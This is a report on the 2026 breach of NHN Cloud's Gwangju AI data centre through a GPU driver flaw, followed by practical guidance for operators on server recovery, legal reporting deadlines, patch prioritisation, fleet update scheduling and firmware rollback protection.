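In late 2026, attackers broke into NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers. The breach affected its Gwangju data centre, the site of the country's National AI Data Center. NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, according to *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (Antipov, 2026). The Gwangju centre runs AI work for about 200 institutions and companies and received NVIDIA B300 GPUs in August, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

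The first known attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. Citing NHN Cloud's notice, 이 (2026) reported in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* that the attackers exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter a container. The company later found malware on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems.

NHN Cloud confirmed the breach on 5 December, according to an account cited in KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*. It published its notice on 6 December, according to *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026) by China's state broadcaster, 央视, although 이 gives 7 December. It also reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and began notifying affected customers individually.

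The company blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used and revoked access rights that might have leaked. It also disabled the programming interface (API) of a compromised management tool. Emergency work on the infrastructure ended at 9 a.m. on 7 December, when the company restored API access in all its regions. KBY Technologies also says that it installed unspecified patches and opened a channel for compensation claims.

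NHN Cloud has not named the flaws used in the breach. On 30 September, NVIDIA disclosed five serious flaws in its GPU drivers, most of which could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. Nobody has established a link between these flaws and the breach, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). The disclosure came 60 days before the first known attempt, but prompt updates alone couldn't have stopped the attackers if they used an unknown flaw.

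The company also hasn't explained how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors. They may have used a driver flaw to take control of the machine running the container. Or they may have used the compromised management tool, since a tool that controls many servers may hold credentials for their hypervisors. The second route would be worse for the fleet because the attackers could have reached servers that never ran a vulnerable driver.

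NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal information by 7 December. Faisal reports that the content of services on some customers' servers was exposed, but the other accounts don't include this, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Restoring servers after a hypervisor breach

None of the coverage of the NHN Cloud breach mentions firmware tampering. That is weak evidence that the firmware is clean, because the company hasn't described any firmware checks. An attacker who controls a hypervisor usually has as much control over the physical server as a bare-metal tenant does, and could have changed firmware or settings that reinstalling the hypervisor wouldn't reset.

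An operator in this position could divide its servers by how close the attackers came to them.

| Servers | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Hypervisors with malware, and machines that the attackers used | Save evidence, reflash everything, replace the BMC's settings, then check every component |
| Servers that the compromised tool or leaked credentials could control | Check every component, reflash the BMC and repair anything that fails |
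| Other servers with the vulnerable driver | Update the driver, search the logs, and move the server up a group if anything looks wrong |
| Servers with neither the driver nor a connection to the tool | Follow the normal handoff checks |

The search has to start earlier than 29 November, which is only the date of the first attempt that NHN Cloud recorded. It also has to include servers that changed tenants before the company isolated the attackers' machines, because the attackers could have compromised a server that the company rented to someone else the next day.

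The operator should collect signed reports from the B300 GPUs. Those reports don't cover the host driver, where this attack began, so the operator has to check the host separately with a trusted startup image and measured boot.

Customers whose virtual machines ran on a compromised hypervisor should also replace the passwords and keys stored in them. If they were training a model there, they should compare the latest checkpoint with one from before the intrusion, or go back to the earlier one.

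### Legal duties and deadlines

An operator that finds altered firmware may have to tell the authorities within a day. The main rules differ in whom they cover and what counts as a reportable event.

| Rule | Who has to report | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours and fuller report in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the fuller report for an incident |
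| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre providers, among others | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later |
| US securities rules | Companies with shares listed in the US | An incident that the company judges important to investors | Four business days after that judgement |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Organisations that CISA's final rule covers | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident and 24 for a payment, once the rule is in force |
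| Korean Network Act | Online service providers, among others | A cyber intrusion | 24 hours after learning of it |
| Korean Cloud Computing Act | Cloud providers | An intrusion, a leak of customer information or a long outage | Notice to customers without delay |

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. They apply to makers such as NVIDIA and AMI, but normally not to an operator that only rents out their products. A flaw counts as exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. An operator's report could supply that evidence, and the maker would then have 24 hours to warn the authorities.

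NIS2 applies to the operator itself. Under the European Commission's detailed rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if a suspected attack has compromised the confidentiality or integrity of customers' data. There is no minimum number of customers, so one tenant's altered model could be enough. The reporting deadlines start when the operator, after an initial assessment, is reasonably certain that a significant incident has happened.

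The United States has no single reporting rule for private cloud companies. The reporting deadline under securities law depends on whether the incident matters to investors, so a single altered GPU would rarely qualify. CIRCIA, passed in 2022, will require reporting only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA has postponed that rule, so an operator would need to check its current status. Federal customers can set stricter terms. For example, defence contractors have to report certain incidents within 72 hours.

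**South Korea.** The 24-hour limit has applied since August 2024 and runs from when the provider learns of the intrusion. If NHN Cloud first learned of the breach on 5 December, its deadline was the next day. If its staff had recognised the attempt of 29 November as an intrusion at the time, the deadline would have been 30 November. The coverage doesn't include the time of the report to KISA, so it is unclear whether the company met the deadline. A leak of personal data can also require a separate report to Korea's privacy regulator within 72 hours.

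A failed attestation can have a harmless cause, so it does not by itself trigger any of these duties. It should still lead to an assessment, and an operator that ignored repeated failures would struggle to argue later that it had no reason to suspect an attack. A practical policy is to give staff a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, to find a harmless explanation. If they find signs of an attack instead, lawyers should join the assessment immediately.

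Contracts can require more than the law does. A tenant with a valuable model can ask for notice of every unexplained measurement on its servers, whatever the cause turns out to be.

### Deciding what to fix first

No operator can investigate every published flaw. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the catalogue of published flaws had gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November, or over 300 a day. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, which would be about 1,400 of the year's first 100,000.

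The quickest way to shorten the list is to compare it with the baseline. An operator that knows every firmware and driver version on its servers can discard most new entries automatically. Without that record, it will lose time in an emergency. In October 2026, South Korean officials published a warning about a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, 20 minutes after confirming it. But two days later, the head of KISA couldn't tell parliament how many vulnerable systems were in use or how many had the fix, 안 and 서 report.

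The next step is to ask what a tenant could do with each remaining flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Priority |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and a tenant or outsider can reach it | Start now, and consider interrupting jobs |
| A tenant can use it to leave something behind | Fix before the next handoff, and refuse the old version |
| A tenant can use it against others who share the server | Fix quickly on shared servers; use the next regular bundle elsewhere |
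| Only the operator's own staff can reach it | Restrict access, and fix in the next regular bundle |

Published severity scores are a useful starting point, but they can understate flaws that require administrator rights, which a bare-metal tenant already has. The operator should also consider how flaws combine. For example, a driver flaw that lets a container tenant take over the host is more serious if the BMC has a flaw that requires administrator rights on the host.

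The driver flaw in the NHN Cloud case belongs in the top row. NHN Cloud hadn't identified the flaw, so other operators couldn't look it up, but they could still install NVIDIA's latest driver, limit who may start containers on shared hosts, and watch for unexpected outside connections.

### Updating 1,000 servers

Suppose an operator has 1,000 affected servers and can update 50 at a time, with each group taking two hours. If every server is idle, updating all 20 groups takes 40 hours.

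At NICo's default limit of 16 servers per group, the same work takes 63 groups and 126 hours, or more than five days. Larger groups would shorten the job, but a faulty release would disable more servers before anyone noticed. A sensible compromise is to update ten servers first, run real work on them for a day, and then continue in groups of 50.

Now suppose 60% of the servers are tied up in 30-day training runs. Updating the 400 idle servers takes 16 hours. The operator has several choices for the other 600.

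**The operator can wait for runs to end.** If the runs started on different days, about 20 servers become free each day. A server waits 15 days on average, so the 600 servers spend 9,000 server-days on the old version. If all 600 belong to one run that has just started, the total doubles to 18,000. Waiting wastes no computing time and is reasonable for a flaw that a tenant can't use to harm anyone else.

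The operator can interrupt jobs by asking tenants to save a checkpoint and stop. If each server runs its own job, each job loses two hours, which is under 0.3% of a 30-day run and totals 1,200 server-hours across all 600 servers. But if one job needs all 600 servers, updating them 50 at a time stops the whole job for 24 hours and loses 14,400 server-hours, or 3.3% of the run. Updating all 600 at once would reduce the loss to 1,200 server-hours, but a bad release could stop the entire job.

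An operator with idle servers can move a large job onto updated servers with only two short pauses. It first updates the 400 idle servers, which takes 16 hours, then pauses the job and moves 400 servers' worth of work onto them. It then updates 200 of the freed servers, which takes eight hours, and pauses the job again to move the rest. After 24 hours, the whole job is on updated servers. This works only if the idle servers are of the same kind and have the same fast network connections, and if no other customer needs them that day.

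The operator can isolate a flaw by blocking the route to it while the job keeps running. If an attacker reaches a BMC flaw over the management network, restricting that network to a few trusted machines may be enough. If a container tenant can exploit a driver flaw, network rules do little to protect other tenants on the same host, so the operator has to move those tenants to another host.

| Choice for the 600 busy servers | When the last tenant leaves the old version | Main cost |
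|---|---|---|
| Wait | Up to 30 days | A long period of exposure |
| Interrupt in groups of 50, busy servers first | 24 hours | 1,200 to 14,400 server-hours |
| Move one large job | 24 hours | Two pauses and the use of 400 idle servers |
| Isolate | Up to 30 days | Restrictions on the tenant, and a flaw that is still present |

When attackers are already using a flaw, interrupting or moving a tenant's job is usually justified, because the tenant can resume the job from a checkpoint but can't undo the theft of a model. The operator should reserve the right to do this in its contracts, because a tenant guaranteed 30 uninterrupted days may otherwise refuse.

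The operator also doesn't control every update. Bare-metal tenants often install their own GPU driver, so when NVIDIA fixes a driver flaw, the operator has to tell those tenants and rely on them to install the fix. The operator can update the driver on shared container hosts, where a driver flaw endangers the most customers.

### Servers that NICo skips

To avoid interrupting tenants, NICo schedules automatic updates only on healthy servers that have no tenant. This is a good rule for routine maintenance because updating a server in use could destroy a tenant's work, and an update is more likely to fail on a server that already has a fault.

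During an emergency, the same rule keeps servers in long runs on the old version until the tenant leaves, and servers with a health alert on it until someone repairs them. The servers with alerts are easy to forget. If a technician replaces a fan and clears the alert, the server could return to the pool before the scheduler updates it.

An operator can close this gap by requiring the new version for admission. A server with the old firmware then can't go to a new tenant, however it became available. The operator should also keep a daily list of servers that still need the update, with a reason and an expected date for each. Even when 95% of a 1,000-server fleet has been updated, the remaining 50 servers may all be assigned to the tenants with the most valuable models.

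To fix an urgent flaw, staff have to work around the rule by arranging a pause with the tenant, releasing the server and letting the update run. Releasing the server also starts NICo's cleanup, which erases the server's drives, so the tenant first has to copy its checkpoints elsewhere.

### Refusing the old version

Once a server has the fix, someone with enough access could try to reinstall the old firmware and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum security version on the device, often in fuses or protected memory, and blocking any firmware below it. The stored value can only increase.

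A verifier can enforce a similar minimum in software by rejecting reports from old releases. The verifier's rule is easy to reverse, but it acts only when someone checks the server. The device's rule works at every startup, even during a rental, but may be permanent. The operator should therefore introduce them in stages:

1. Add the new bundle to the baseline, and keep accepting the old one on named servers that are waiting for the update.
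2. Stop admitting new tenants to servers with the old bundle.
3. When the last server has the update, make the verifier refuse the old bundle everywhere.
4. After the new release has run without trouble for a few weeks, raise the minimum version in the devices, if the maker lets operators control it.

The operator should move faster if attackers are using the flaw. On some products, the operator can't delay raising the minimum allowed version, because the new firmware raises it as soon as it runs. That is a reason to test the firmware on a few servers first, and this behavior should be documented in the bulletin or release notes.

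Many devices keep a backup copy of their firmware for recovery. If the operator raises the minimum firmware version to 4 while the backup is still at 3, the device may reject the backup during recovery. The operator should update both copies and check both measurements before raising the minimum.

A firmware update can also change a GPU's attestation key, because the GPU derives the key from its firmware measurements. An operator that recorded only the old attestation certificate might mistake the update for a swapped GPU. The operator should first check the certificate for the GPU itself, which the update doesn't change, and then record the new attestation certificate.

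When the operator withdraws an old version, it should keep that version's reference values for as long as it keeps reports from past rentals. It needs the values to interpret those reports, especially if someone discovers months later that attackers were using the flaw. It should mark the old values as refused, with the date and the CVE numbers.

The maker can also withdraw a version by revoking the certificate on its manifest. Every server with that version then fails its next check, including any that restart during a long run and have to attest again. If 600 servers are still waiting for an update, one revocation could keep them all from resuming work. The operator should ask the maker for advance notice of revocations and keep enough updated spare servers to restart its most important jobs.
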